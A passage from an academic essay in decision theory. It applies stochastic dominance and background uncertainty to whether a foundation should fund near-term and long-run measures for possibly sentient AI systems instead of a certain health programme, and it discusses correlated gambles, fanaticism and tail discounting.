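| Must fund from a scale of about | 2 × 10^3 LE | 10^10 LE | 10^31 LE |
| Equivalent IQR | 2.8 × 10^3 LE | 1.4 × 10^10 LE | 1.4 × 10^31 LE |

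The near-term measure is not a Pascalian gamble, because people take chances of one in 200 seriously in ordinary life and the payoff isn't enormous. If the foundation's project were the only thing of value, a cautious foundation could refuse to fund the measure. With utility equal to the square root of value, for example, the health programme has an expected utility of 3.2 and the measure 0.5. But a foundation that ranks whole worlds must fund the measure once its background has an IQR of about 2,800 LE. Tarsney's minimum IQR for someone who cares about total welfare is more than 300,000 times that. With a background that wide, the requirement threshold is within one part in 100,000 of the break-even point for expected value.

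The long-run policy is Pascalian, since nearly all of its expected value comes from a one-in-a-billion chance. Reasonable people will disagree about it, because the scale it needs, 10^10 LE, is close to the widths that a careful person might defend. An IQR of 0.14 LE for the average value of all past human lives is enough. But someone who gives more than a one-in-ten probability to a narrower hypothesis, with a scale of 10^9 LE, may decline the policy however wide the alternatives are, because the narrow hypothesis alone keeps the threshold above 10^-9.

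A larger payoff would not lower the threshold here, so the estimates for the galaxy and the affectable universe do not affect whether the foundation must fund the policy.

Stochastic dominance almost certainly doesn't require accepting the mugger's offer, even though its expected value is 10^29 times that of the health programme. The prize is a million times the number of digital persons that Newberry allows for the whole affectable universe, so each of them would need a life worth a million human lives. A background with a scale of 10^31 LE is also very hard to justify, because the foundation would have to give a scale of 10^9 LE a probability below about 10^-22. It is difficult to imagine evidence about the universe that could support so much confidence.

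Some measures to protect AI systems are Pascalian gambles, and others are ordinary risks. The near-term measure and the mugger's offer are alike only in that both are meant to benefit machines that may not be sentient.

### When dominance forbids protection

All three cases have a higher expected value than the health programme, so stochastic dominance can leave them optional but cannot forbid them. The foundation may therefore either pay the mugger or refuse.

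Cutting d for the near-term measure from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers p to 0.0005 and the expected value to 5 LE, half that of the health programme. On a narrow background the foundation could still fund the measure. Once ρ reaches about 8,000 LE, though, the health programme dominates, and the foundation must not fund the measure, even as a precaution against terrible outcomes.

A wide background is much less likely to rule out the long-run policy. The policy's expected value is below 10 LE only if p is below 10^-19. Even if p were half of that, the health programme would dominate only on a background with a scale of about 8 × 10^19 LE. For anyone who ranks whole worlds, near-term measures therefore tend to be either compulsory or forbidden, and attitudes to risk make little difference. Long-run policies usually leave a great deal of room for choice.

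### Why q rarely decides the verdict

Whether AI systems are or could be conscious, the subject of most public argument about AI welfare, matters surprisingly little for the long-run policy. The scale the foundation needs is s/(q × d). If d is 2 × 10^-9 and q is 0.15, the forecasters' median for 2040, the foundation must fund the policy once ρ is about 3.3 × 10^10 LE. If q is 0.65, the median for 2100 among all participants, the figure is about 7.7 × 10^9 LE, lower by a factor of a little over four. If q stays at 0.5 and d is a thousand times lower, the required scale is a thousand times wider, at 10^13 LE. An error of that size in d would not be surprising, since there is no published estimate of it.

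The width of the background varies just as much. Based on Tarsney's sources of uncertainty about Earth alone, it ranges from 10^9 LE for human lives to 10^15 LE for someone who counts fish and birds. No change in q could offset a difference that large, since even proof of sentience would only double p for someone who puts q at one half.

The near-term measure is different when it is close to breaking even, because the choice then depends on q. With d at 0.1 and a scale of 10^5 LE, the foundation must fund the measure if q is above about 0.0105. The survey's figure for 2025 and the 0.08 from Shiller and colleagues are both well above that, and only someone near the sceptical end of the assessments by Chandaria and colleagues would put q lower. But if d is 0.01, the critical value of q is about 0.105. Someone who puts q at 0.08 must then fund the health programme, while someone who puts it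 at 0.11 must fund the AI measure. Both values are well within the range that informed people defend, and neither person is more cautious than the other.

Research on consciousness may still be worth funding, because evidence about sentience can raise d as well as q. A developer who would ignore a speculative warning might act on a convincing result. This could increase p much more than the direct effect of raising q from one in two to near certainty. To change the verdict on a long-run policy, an advocate would therefore do better to show that research changes what developers do, and that the change lasts.

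Imprecise probabilities can also permit a foundation to decline the long-run policy. If it allows any value of d from 10^-12 to 10^-7, with q at 0.5, it must fund the policy only if ρ is at least 2 × 10^13 LE, the threshold at the lowest value of d.

### Near-term suffering against the long run

A foundation guided by stochastic dominance does not have to accept a common argument against spending money on present AI systems, because that argument depends on comparing expected values. If all the suffering of AI systems in the next few decades is worth at most 10^10 human lives, and the long-run future could contain 10^60, then near-term suffering seems negligible except where relieving it affects the long run.

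We can put the near-term measure in place of the health programme and ask when the long-run policy dominates it. On a Laplace background this happens if

p₂ ≥ p₁ × (1 − e^(−a₁/ρ)) / (1 − e^(−a₂/ρ)),

where p₁ and a₁ belong to the near-term measure and p₂ and a₂ to the long-run policy. Since the near-term prize is tiny beside the background, the measure behaves almost exactly like a certain gain of its expected value, 50 LE. The right side is close to 50/ρ, so the long-run policy dominates once ρ is about 5 × 10^10 LE.

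For a scale of 2 × 10^10 LE, the foundation must prefer either AI measure to the health programme but may choose freely between the two. It may fund the near-term measure even though the long-run policy has an expected value two billion times higher. If the near-term measure had a higher expected value of 5,000 LE, the foundation could choose it for any ρ below 5 × 10^12 LE.

The choice may be less stark in practice. Birnbaum points out that most interventions plausibly affect both near-term and far-future digital minds, though in different proportions. For example, better methods for assessing the welfare of current systems look useful in the near term but less clearly useful later.

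### How much welfare one machine can have

The figures for a have so far assumed that each sentient system has about as much at stake as a person, but it might have far more. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes several ways a digital mind could benefit more than a human from the same resources. Its owners can copy it quickly and exactly. It might think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than we do, fitting many years of experience into one. Its designers might remove the boredom and tolerance that limit human pleasure or, more speculatively, give it pleasures and pains outside the human range.

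Survey participants were mostly sceptical that minds with more than a thousand times human welfare capacity would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind. A system might also have much less at stake than a person, and one participant expected large numbers of such systems to appear before any that met the survey's definition.

It isn't clear how many subjects to count. Chandaria and colleagues discuss the philosopher David Chalmers's question of what a user of a language model is talking to, which could be the model itself, a particular piece of hardware, or a thread that exists only for one conversation. If every thread is a subject, one widely used model might amount to millions of moral patients. The choice of what to count as a subject could alone change the value of a by a factor of a million.

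To allow for this uncertainty, we replace 1 − e^(−a/ρ) in the requirement threshold with its average over the possible values of a, weighted by their probabilities. The long shot dominates if

p × average of (1 − e^(−a/ρ)) ≥ 1 − e^(−s/ρ).

When prizes are much smaller than the background, the expression being averaged is close to a/ρ, so only the average prize matters. When they are much larger, it is close to 1, and increasing them further adds almost nothing.

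Suppose that, if the near-term measure succeeds, there is a 99 per cent chance that the prize is 10,000 LE and a 1 per cent chance that it is 10^8 LE because each system has 10,000 times the welfare we assumed. This lowers the requirement threshold only from 0.00105 to 0.00096 when the scale is 10^5 LE, but from 0.001 to about 0.00001 when it is 10^9 LE.

Speculation about welfare ranges has little effect when background uncertainty is narrow and a very large effect when it is wide. With the wide background, the foundation must fund the measure even if p is one in 10,000. It would then be spending money that could certainly save ten lives on a measure with an expected value of about 101 LE. Only 1 LE of that comes from the case in which the systems are no more sensitive than people, and the other 100 LE come from a one-in-a-million chance that they are more sensitive. A near-term measure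 can therefore also be a Pascalian gamble if its payoff depends on guesses about extraordinary minds.

### If the measure might do harm

The simple model leaves out measures that backfire. For example, reducing the number of sentient systems that companies create is meant to prevent suffering, but it would prevent happiness instead if their lives would have been good. Caviola and Saad asked participants whether the total welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one was created. The answers leaned slightly positive, though a fifth of the participants expected a negative total.

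We can add a probability b that the measure causes a loss as large as the gain it might have brought. On a Laplace background, the measure now dominates the health programme if

p × (1 − e^(−a/ρ)) − b × (e^(a/ρ) − 1) ≥ 1 − e^(−s/ρ).

For the near-term measure with a scale of 10^5 LE, this holds as long as b is below about 0.0036. The foundation must fund the measure even if it is 70 per cent as likely to cause the loss as to bring the gain.

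The long-run policy's dominance is far more sensitive to a possible loss. Suppose the policy's chance of causing a loss of 10^20 LE is only a thousandth of its chance of success, so that b is 10^-12. Its expected value hardly changes, but it now dominates the health programme only if ρ is at least 1.4 × 10^19 LE, over a billion times the scale that was enough when it could do no harm. On a narrower background, a loss of that size takes the total down to levels that it would otherwise have almost no chance of falling to. The small chance of the loss then reduces the probability of exceeding those levels by more than the policy's chance of success increases it.

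Heavier tails help, because they make very low totals less unlikely, but not enough. With a Cauchy background whose IQR is 1.4 × 10^12 LE, a hundred times the width that was enough with a Laplace background and no chance of harm, b would have to be below about a billionth of p. Anyone who argues that dominance requires a long-run policy for digital minds therefore needs to be almost certain that the policy could not backfire on the same scale. It is hard to see how anyone could be that certain when we know so little about which lives would be good for a machine.

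## When machine sentience links the gambles to one another and to the rest of the universe

Finding out whether machines are sentient would probably tell the foundation something about how much welfare the rest of the universe contains, but the verdicts on the near-term measure and the long-run policy were reached on the assumption that it would not. If computers can be sentient on Earth, they can be sentient elsewhere, and other civilizations may have filled whole regions of space with digital minds. The same fact would then help to determine both whether the AI measure can do any good and how wide the foundation's background uncertainty is.

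### Why independence is a strong assumption here

Tarsney and Pomatto et al. assume independence in their theorems, and Mu et al. assume that a person's wealth is independent of the bet she is offered. The strip calculations also relied on independence, because they multiplied the chance of success by the chance that the background falls just short, which is valid only if the two are independent.

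The reasons people give for and against digital sentience are general, so whichever side is right is right in every galaxy. In the survey by Caviola and Saad, participants who thought digital minds possible argued that what matters about a brain is how it functions, not what it is made of. Sceptics suggested that experience might require biology. Caviola and Saad told participants to ignore digital minds made by other civilizations, or by anyone simulating our universe, partly because such speculative hypotheses could greatly change the estimates, but a foundation that ranks whole worlds cannot ignore those minds.

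Tarsney remarks that we are much less sure how many beings with welfare there are than how many inhabited planets there are, particularly where planets have produced advanced civilizations. If the number of such beings depends on whether computers can have experiences, this part of the background uncertainty is not independent of the AI measure. Future choices, another of Tarsney's sources of background uncertainty, raise the same problem. If a single fact decided a trillion choices with a standard deviation of 1 LE each, their combined standard deviation would be a trillion LE, rather than the million it would be if the choices were independent. But we could not use the extra width in the theorems if it came from the same fact as the gamble's payoff.

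The background may not be independent of the agent's choice either. Tarsney leaves open whether the probabilities should reflect only what a choice causes or also what it is evidence for. Funding the AI measure cannot affect a distant galaxy, but if foundations there reason as this one does, its decision is some evidence about theirs. We set this aside because the link through sentience arises on either view.

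### Two backgrounds instead of one

The following calculations are ours, not Tarsney's. Let q be the probability that digital sentience is possible, and suppose for now that if it is possible, the systems the foundation could help are sentient. The background has a Laplace distribution centred at zero, with scale ρ_T if digital sentience is possible and a smaller scale ρ_N if it is not.

Consider the chance that the total reaches the centre. The AI measure makes the difference only if digital sentience is possible, the measure succeeds, and the background falls short by no more than a. If a is small beside ρ_T, the chance of all three is q × d × a/(2ρ_T). The health programme makes up any shortfall of up to s, whether or not machines can be sentient. It therefore adds q × s/(2ρ_T) + (1 − q) × s/(2ρ_N). The AI measure does at least as well if

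q × d × a ≥ s × (q + (1 − q) × ρ_T/ρ_N).

The left side is the expected gain from the AI measure. If the two scales are equal, the bracket is 1 and the measure only has to match the health programme in expected value. If q is 0.1 and ρ_T is a thousand times ρ_N, the bracket is about 900, so the expected gain has to be about 900 times the sure gain. The condition is hardest to meet at the centre, because further out a growing share of the probability belongs to the wide background, where the measure can work.

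A total near the centre is strong evidence against digital sentience, because the narrow background is a thousand times more likely than the wide one to land there. Someone who learned that the background was within a few lives of the centre would have to lower her probability of digital sentience from one in ten to about one in 9,000. When the payoffs are small compared with both background scales, a higher expected value on average is no longer enough for the AI measure to dominate, and it must have the higher expected value given every possible background total.

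This overturns the earlier conclusion that any background wider than a few thousand LE makes the near-term measure compulsory. The measure has an expected value of 50 LE, against a sure 10 LE for the alternative, and with q at 0.05 it dominates only if ρ_T is less than about 5.2 times ρ_N. The same limit applies if the measure prevents suffering instead of creating happiness, because both backgrounds are symmetric.

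### Why an enormous prize escapes the problem

For prizes of any size, the requirement threshold is very nearly

p ≥ (q × (1 − e^(−s/ρ_T)) + (1 − q) × (1 − e^(−s/ρ_N))) / (1 − e^(−a/ρ_T)).

The table compares it with the threshold for an equally uncertain background that is independent of the gamble. Here s is 10 LE, q is 0.1, ρ_N is 10^9 LE and ρ_T is 10^12 LE.

| Prize a (LE) | Required p if the background is independent | Required p if sentience links them |
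|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1.0 × 10^-3 | none is high enough |
| 10^7 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 9.0 × 10^-4 |
| 10^10 | 1.0 × 10^-8 | 9.0 × 10^-7 |
| 10^12 | 9.3 × 10^-9 | 1.4 × 10^-8 |
| 10^14 | 9.0 × 10^-9 | 9.0 × 10^-9 |

In the top row, the formula gives a required p of 0.9, but p cannot exceed q, which is 0.1. So even a measure certain to work on sentient machines would not dominate.

In the bottom row the link makes no difference. Half of the background lies below the centre, however wide it is, and a prize far larger than ρ_T moves nearly all of that half above the centre. A small prize moves only the worlds just below the centre, which are rare when the background is wide. With an enormous prize the threshold is close to (1 − q) × s/ρ_N, so the narrower scale determines it, as it did when the two were independent.

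The link therefore undermines the requirement to take ordinary measures but not Pascalian ones, the reverse of what one might have hoped. The requirement to take the near-term measure is the easiest to lose, although it looked the most secure.

### Caution is no longer a reason to decline

Someone would have to have an unusual attitude to risk to decline the near-term measure because of the link. Pomatto and colleagues also study second-order stochastic dominance, which holds when one option is at least as good as another for every expected-utility maximizer whose utility rises with value, but never at an increasing rate. These are the people we would ordinarily call cautious or neutral about risk. By our calculation, the AI measure is better for all of them once its expected gain is about 1.9 times the sure gain, however much wider ρ_T is than ρ_N.

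This figure comes from considering someone who values extra welfare only until the total reaches some point M. Any cautious utility function combines such attitudes. The worst M for the AI measure is a little above the centre, where nearly all of the narrow background is below M but only about half of the wide one is. An extra life then counts with a probability of about 0.95 overall, and 0.5 if digital sentience is possible. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.9, and the near-term measure's expected gain is five times the sure gain.

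The foundation will decline only if it cares more about whether the total passes some middling level than about escaping a terrible one. A utility function with both a floor and a ceiling has this shape over some range of totals, but one like the square-root foundation's, in which each extra unit of value matters less than the last, never does.

The figure of 1.9 assumes that digital sentience would widen the background without moving its centre. If the universe's digital minds would mostly be happy, so that the centre moved up by ρ_T, the figure would rise to about 5, because the measure would do good mainly in worlds that were already going well. If they would mostly suffer, so that the centre moved down by the same amount, the figure would fall to 1.2.

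The link can also permit a foundation to fund a measure that stochastic dominance had ruled out. With d at 0.01, the near-term measure has an expected value of 5 LE, and without the link the health programme dominates it on any background with a scale above about 8,000 LE. If the link holds, terrible totals occur almost only in worlds where digital sentience is possible, which are the worlds where the measure can help. Its expected value in those worlds is 100 LE, so a cautious person can again fund it as a precaution. When payoffs are small, the health programme dominates only if it would be the better bet even for someone certain of digital sentience.

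### How strong the link is likely to be

Two features of the example exaggerate the effect. The first is that it treats the general fact and the particular one as the same. The median participant in the survey gave a 90 per cent probability that digital minds are possible in principle, while estimates for any particular system run far lower. Write g for the probability of the general fact. The condition becomes

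p × a ≥ s × (g + (1 − g) × ρ_T/ρ_N).

With g at 0.9 and the same ratio of 1,000, the AI measure needs about 101 times the sure gain instead of 900. The prohibition also stays in place, because when digital minds are already 90 per cent likely to be possible, learning that they are possible raises the weaker near-term measure's expected value only from 5 LE to about 5.6 LE, which is still less than 10 LE.

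The second is that digital minds may be possible even if no one has made any. Sandberg and colleagues found a substantial probability that we are alone, and an empty universe contains no digital minds whatever computers can do. Suppose that the probability g that digital sentience is possible is 0.1, and that if it is possible, the background still has a 0.5 chance of staying narrow. The required ratio of expected gain to sure gain then falls from 900 to less than 2. The ratio is roughly the overall probability of a narrow background, 0.95, divided by its probability if digital sentience is possible, 0.5. If g is 0.9 instead, the ratio is only 1.1.

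The background could also be wide without other civilizations, because people on Earth may create digital minds that the foundation's grant does not affect. The survey's median probability that anyone ever creates digital minds is 73 per cent. Dividing this by the 90 per cent for possibility gives a probability of about 81 per cent that someone creates them if they are possible, though this is a crude way to use two medians. If their creation always made the background wide, and nothing else did, the required ratio would be 27 per cent divided by 19 per cent, or about 1.4.

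So the link matters a great deal only to someone who thinks that, if digital sentience is possible, the background is almost certainly vastly wider. In the near-term example, where q is 0.05 and the measure's expected value is five times the sure gain, the foundation must still fund the measure if it thinks that, were digital sentience possible, the background would have at least about a one in five chance of being narrow. That probability seems easy to defend, given how little anyone knows about other civilizations.

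### Many long shots and a single fact

Sentience also links the gambles to one another. Funders may back thousands of measures for AI systems, and all of them will fail if the systems feel nothing. In the first case, the gambles are independent of each other and of the background, the background has a single Laplace scale ρ, and each prize is far larger than ρ.

For any total to the left of the centre, a sure gain of s multiplies the chance of falling short by e^(−s/ρ). The long shot multiplies it by 1 − p, because one success makes up almost any shortfall. The long shot therefore dominates if 1 − p is no greater than e^(−s/ρ). Over n independent gambles, the two factors become (1 − p)^n and e^(−ns/ρ). Whichever factor is smaller for one gamble is also smaller for n, so the threshold is exactly the same.

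Now let every gamble depend on whether the same systems are sentient. If they are, each measure succeeds independently with probability d. The chance that at least one succeeds is q × (1 − (1 − d)^n), which cannot exceed q however many measures there are. The sure gains keep adding up. A policy of always choosing the long shot therefore dominates a policy of always choosing the sure thing only while the total sacrifice is below

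−ρ × ln(1 − q).

For q = 0.1 and ρ = 10^9 LE, that is about 1.05 × 10^8 LE. Suppose each grant gives up ten certain lives and d is one in a million. Then p is 10^-7, which is ten times the requirement threshold for a single choice.

| Number of grants | Lives given up | Chance of success needed for dominance | Chance that at least one succeeds, independent | Chance that at least one succeeds, one shared fact |
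|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.000001% | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |
| 1 million | 10 million | 1.0% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 10 million | 100 million | 9.5% | 63% | 10% |
| 20 million | 200 million | 18% | 86% | 10% |

After about 10.5 million grants the policy is no longer compulsory. Its expected value is still far higher than that of the health programmes because the prizes are enormous, but there is a 90 per cent chance that it achieves nothing and loses more than 100 million lives.

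A cautious person might accept a thousand independent long shots but refuse just one on its own. If all thousand depend on the same fact, she loses her reason to accept them. The argument for expected value from Pomatto and colleagues does not give her another reason, because it applies only to independent gambles.

The limit depends, though, on whether the measures all concern the same kind of system. If half concerned language models and half concerned simulated brains, and the two questions were independent with a probability of 0.1 each, the chance that at least one kind is sentient would be 0.19 and the limit on the total sacrifice would double. The survey's participants thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems. The two questions are not fully independent, since neither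 kind could be sentient if sentience requires biology. The true limit would therefore lie between the original limit and double that amount.

### One grant or the whole policy

Each of the 20 million grants, taken alone, dominates a health programme, but the policy of making all 20 million does not. One might think that the foundation has to decide whether to evaluate the grants individually or as a single policy.

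Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, defends the longer view. In one of his examples, one response to an epidemic has an even chance of saving all 1,000 infected people, and another is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the safe response. But over 100 independent cases, the risky response has only a 2.8 per cent chance of failing to save more people than the safe one. Nobody faces the same epidemic 100 times, so Zhao does not rely on exact repetition. He argues that any choice belongs to a longer series of different choices, and that all but the most risk-averse people would want to choose the higher expected value throughout a long enough series. To the extent that the preferred series should guide each choice in it, he concludes, we should maximize expected value every time.

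Suppose, however, that all 100 epidemics come from one strain and that the risky drug either works against it or does not. The risky policy then has an even chance of saving 100,000 people or nobody, while the safe policy is certain to save 40,000. The series is as risky as the single case, only a hundred times larger. If the series should guide the single choice, it no longer gives a cautious person any reason to take the risk. Zhao's principle supports the long shots only where their results are largely independent, and measures for possibly sentient machines fit that condition poorly.

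On the other hand, dominance is a rule about the options an agent actually has. In Tarsney's version, an option is permissible only if no other option in the same situation dominates it. A foundation with one grant to make cannot choose a policy for 20 million grants, and it seems odd to excuse it from a compulsory choice because a much larger choice it doesn't face would be optional.

We think the conflict comes from a mistake in the single comparison, which sets each grant against the original background as if none of the others existed. For a foundation that ranks whole worlds, the grants that it and others have already made are part of the world. If one of them has succeeded, the total is already past any ordinary level, so another success adds little to the chance of reaching one. If none has, each failure makes it more likely that the machines feel nothing. Once the earlier grants are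 counted, the next one dominates a health programme only until about 2.4 million have been made, by which point 24 million lives have been lost.

The answer is the same whether or not the foundation can see the earlier results. Suppose it could, and all 2.4 million grants had failed. Its probability of machine sentience would have fallen from one in ten to one in a hundred, and p would have fallen to the requirement threshold of 10^-8. If the gambles were independent, earlier failures would not change the next attempt's probability of success, so the requirement would never lapse.

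If each step is judged given everything already in place, steps that dominance requires cannot add up to a policy that it does not require. Dominance is transitive, so if each step dominates the one before, the last dominates the first. The foundation is free to stop well before the 10.5 million grants at which the whole policy becomes optional. Decision theorists distinguish a "small world" framing, which isolates a choice, from a "grand world" framing, which includes everything else the agent cares about. Tarsney's argument already depends on the grand world framing, and an agent who counts distant galaxies in the background has little reason to leave out her own previous grant.

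A government or large funder that can bind itself to a rule should judge the rule as a whole, because the rule is then one of its options. On a wide background, the limit for such a policy is still very high, at 1.05 × 10^8 LE. That is about $210 billion at the $2,000 per life in Wilkinson's example, while funding for work on digital minds is in the low millions. On a narrow background with a scale of 10^5 LE, the limit is about 10,500 lives, or $21 million, which one large donor could reach.

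## What to do when neither option dominates

The long-run policy offers a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^20 LE, while the health programme saves ten lives for certain. With background uncertainty on a scale of 10^9 LE, neither option stochastically dominates the other. What the foundation may choose then depends on whether one thinks stochastic dominance is the only requirement on rational choice or one of several.

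Tarsney's weak claim is that a person may choose an option only if no other available option dominates it. His strong claim adds that every undominated option is permissible. Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim, and it is enough to support every verdict so far that requires or forbids an option. Tarsney also defends the strong claim, though he calls it "radically revisionary" and knows of only one earlier advocate, Charles Manski. If the strong claim is true, the foundation may fund the long-run policy or decline it, and neither choice is a mistake about risk. If only the weak claim is true, some further principle may still decide between them.

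### Tarsney's case for the strong claim

Tarsney imagines Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, facing the only choice he will ever make. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500 years and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 150 years, but Tarsney thinks it obvious that Methuselah may choose either.

Now add a magic box that will give him a random number of further years, happy or unhappy, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000 years. The gamble now dominates. Before, Methuselah could defend the safe option by saying that it guaranteed him at least 100 happy years. With the box in play it guarantees nothing of the kind, and the gamble gives him a better chance of at least 100 years, or of any other total he cares to name. (By the Laplace formula, a scale of about 1,600 years would have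 been enough.)

The first half of the story directly supports the strong claim, because there dominance rules out neither option and both seem fine. I would not give this evidence much weight, because the strong claim also implies that Methuselah may turn down a 99.9999 per cent chance of a million happy years for the guaranteed hundred, and far fewer people will find that obvious.

Tarsney also argues that dominance handles cases where expected value fails. Suppose one option gives a 1 per cent chance of infinite value and another gives a 10 per cent chance, and both give 10 otherwise. Both have infinite expected value, so expected value treats them as equally good, while dominance requires the second. In the St Petersburg game, a ticket pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so a person who maximizes expected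 value must pay any finite price for it. On the strong claim, she may decline to pay 100 for it. Dominance also works with moral theories that rank outcomes without assigning them amounts to multiply by probabilities.

These advantages are real, but the weak claim alone provides most of them. Someone could keep dominance as a backup for such cases, as *Infinite Ethics 101* recommends, and use another theory everywhere else.

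### Two more modest conclusions

Tarsney offers two weaker conclusions for readers who don't fully accept his view. The first is that dominance could serve as the decision theory of utilitarians and others who add up value across the whole world, since their background uncertainty is the widest and the easiest to defend. The second is that even people who accept further principles of choice have a new reason to follow expected value in ordinary cases.

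The other approach treats dominance as an addition to expected utility theory. The orthodox axioms already imply the weak claim, so this approach adds only the observation that people often have wide, thick-tailed background uncertainty. Suppose a woman cares only about her lifetime income and always prefers more to less. The axioms allow her any increasing utility function. If she is uncertain enough about the rest of her income, all of those functions rank her options in nearly the same way, roughly by expected money.

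The addition and the strong claim permit the same choices between any two options taken alone. Tarsney notes that a person can prefer one option to another without breaking the orthodox axioms exactly when the other does not dominate it. The two views differ over a series of choices. An expected-utility maximizer uses one utility function for all her choices, so if it levels off early, she declines the long-run policy now and will decline it again next year in the same circumstances. The strong claim would let her decline it now and accept it next year.

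### How much the strong claim permits

One objection is that such a lenient theory permits foolish choices when the background is narrow. With no background uncertainty, it permits giving up the certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,001. But a little background uncertainty rules this out. On a Laplace background, saving the 1,000 for certain dominates once the scale exceeds about 0.22 LE. Tarsney's 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 lives dominates his 0.51 chance of saving ten once the scale exceeds about 2.5 LE. Anyone who ranks whole worlds has far more background uncertainty than these thresholds require.

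The complaint is much stronger against long shots, because the latitude that permits refusing a mugger also permits reckless gambles. At a scale of 10^9 LE, the strong claim permits the foundation to give up a certain 10^19 LE, more lives than the Earth has ever held, for the long-run policy's one-in-a-billion chance of 10^20. The policy's prize is only ten times larger than the sure thing, and its expected value is 100 million times lower. The sure thing does not dominate until the scale reaches about 4 × 10^18 LE.

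An orthodox decision theorist can hardly object, since an expected-utility maximizer whose utility curves steeply upwards may make the same choice. Those of us who do object can repair the strong claim by using second-order dominance, which leaves out people who like risk. If we forbid options dominated in this sense, the foundation must take the certain 10^19 LE, but it may still choose ten certain lives over the policy. This means giving up the idea that all attitudes to risk are equally good, but I doubt that many people held that idea for its own sake.

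### Does "either" count as an answer?

On Tarsney's view, when neither option dominates, both are permissible, and every outcome still has a definite value. *Infinite Ethics 101* criticizes him partly for having to treat the choiceworthiness of a decision as undefined in such cases, which is not quite his view.

A foundation's board might still want more guidance. It cannot easily settle the choice by appealing to the founder's interest in AI or a promise made to a health charity, because Tarsney's measure of value is meant to include every reason the foundation has, so the figures for s and a already reflect them. That leaves the board's attitude to risk. The strong claim doesn't help the board form one, and expected utility theory doesn't help much either, since it requires only that the board have a utility function and stick to it.

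Choosing consistently still has some value, as our own example shows. In its first year, a foundation saves ten lives for certain and declines a long-run policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^20 LE. In its second year, it declines a programme that would certainly save twenty lives and funds another long-run policy with the same odds and prize. With a scale of 10^9 LE, neither option dominates in either year, so the strong claim permits both decisions. Together they save ten lives and give a one-in-a-billion chance of the prize. The opposite choice each year would have saved twenty lives with the same chance of the prize, so the two permissible choices together form a dominated plan.

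Judging each grant against everything already in place does not help here, because these steps are permitted but not required. By the second year, the option of saving twenty lives and funding one long shot is no longer available.

If the foundation foresees both choices, it can compare whole plans in advance and reject the wasteful one, but the strong claim does not require it to keep to the better plan in the second year. An expected-utility maximizer with the same foresight never ends up with the wasteful pair, because the better plan has higher expected utility and she has no reason to abandon it halfway. A less formal remedy is for the foundation to set a fixed limit, such as the maximum number of certain lives it will give up per unit of probability, and apply it every year. It would then in effect be following the more modest proposal, dominance plus a stable attitude to risk. I think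 that is the better view, since it keeps everything dominance can establish and avoids the waste.

### The devil's trades

Adopting a stable attitude to risk still means choosing a particular one, and every candidate has an unwelcome consequence. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that any theory of the value of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory is fanatical, meaning that it prefers any chance of winning, however small, to a sure thing if the prize is large enough. A timid theory implies that, at some point, no larger prize can make up for even a slight fall in the probability of winning. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

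In their example, a man on his deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then for 100 years with a probability 0.1 per cent lower, and so on. Every trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, he holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and he dies shortly afterwards. If he should have stopped, then either some trade was not worth making, which is the timid view, or a series of improvements can lead to something that is not an improvement.

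A similar chain of nineteen trades leads from ten certain lives to the long-run policy. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of winning to about a third, so the expected value more than triples. Anyone who prefers the ten lives to the policy and accepts transitivity must refuse at least one of the trades.

Stochastic dominance gives the foundation a principled point at which it may stop trading. If its background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10^9 LE, accepting each of the first eight trades dominates declining it, and those trades leave the foundation with about a one-in-6,000 chance of a billion LE. The other eleven are optional, because the prizes are then too large relative to the foundation's uncertainty about everything else. Stopping there is a kind of timidity in the trilemma's terms, but dominance only permits the foundation to stop,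 whereas a timid theory of value implies that continuing is no improvement.

### Expected value and bounded utility

If the foundation maximizes expected value, it will fund the policy, which is worth 10^11 LE in expectation, against 10 LE for the alternative. But this rule is reckless, because it also requires the foundation to accept the mugger's offer, and to drop the policy for an even more far-fetched option with a higher expected value. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, points out that, given minimal further assumptions, fanaticism makes any chance of infinite value better than any finite sure thing. Nobody can be completely certain that a given project will not produce infinite value, so the foundation would end up looking for tiny differences in that probability between projects.

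Beckstead and Thomas argue that if we treat moral uncertainty the way expected utility theory treats ordinary uncertainty, anyone with even slight credence in a reckless theory must be reckless too.

Putting a ceiling on utility avoids all this but leads to timidity. Suppose the foundation considers only its own project and has the utility function x/(x + B), which reaches half its maximum at B. The long-run policy then has an expected utility of almost exactly 10^-9 and the health programme about 10/B, so the foundation funds the policy only if B is above 10^10 LE. That is a very large number of lives at which to reach only half the maximum utility, and it is hard to say what would make it too large or too small.

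Barrett opposes recklessness, but he thinks bounded utility is the wrong remedy because it discounts large prizes even when they are likely. In one of his cases, a donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or take a 90 per cent chance of creating 10^27 happy lives. If saving 1,000 lives already brings her close to the upper bound of her utility, she saves the 1,000.

In another case, she is almost sure that the world contains ten billion happy lives, with a 10^-18 chance that it contains only her own. She can add 10^60 lives if the world is big, or a single life if it is small. If the value of ten billion lives is close enough to the upper bound, she prefers to add the single life, even though it will almost certainly never exist. A foundation that ranks whole worlds with a bounded value function could thus make a decision about digital minds that depends on almost empty worlds.

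### Ignoring small probabilities

Barrett himself leans towards discounting small probabilities. In the version he calls tail discounting, we fix a threshold, ignore the best and worst outcomes whose combined probability falls below it, and take the expected value of the rest. It seems that a donor with a threshold of one in a million should dismiss the long-run policy.

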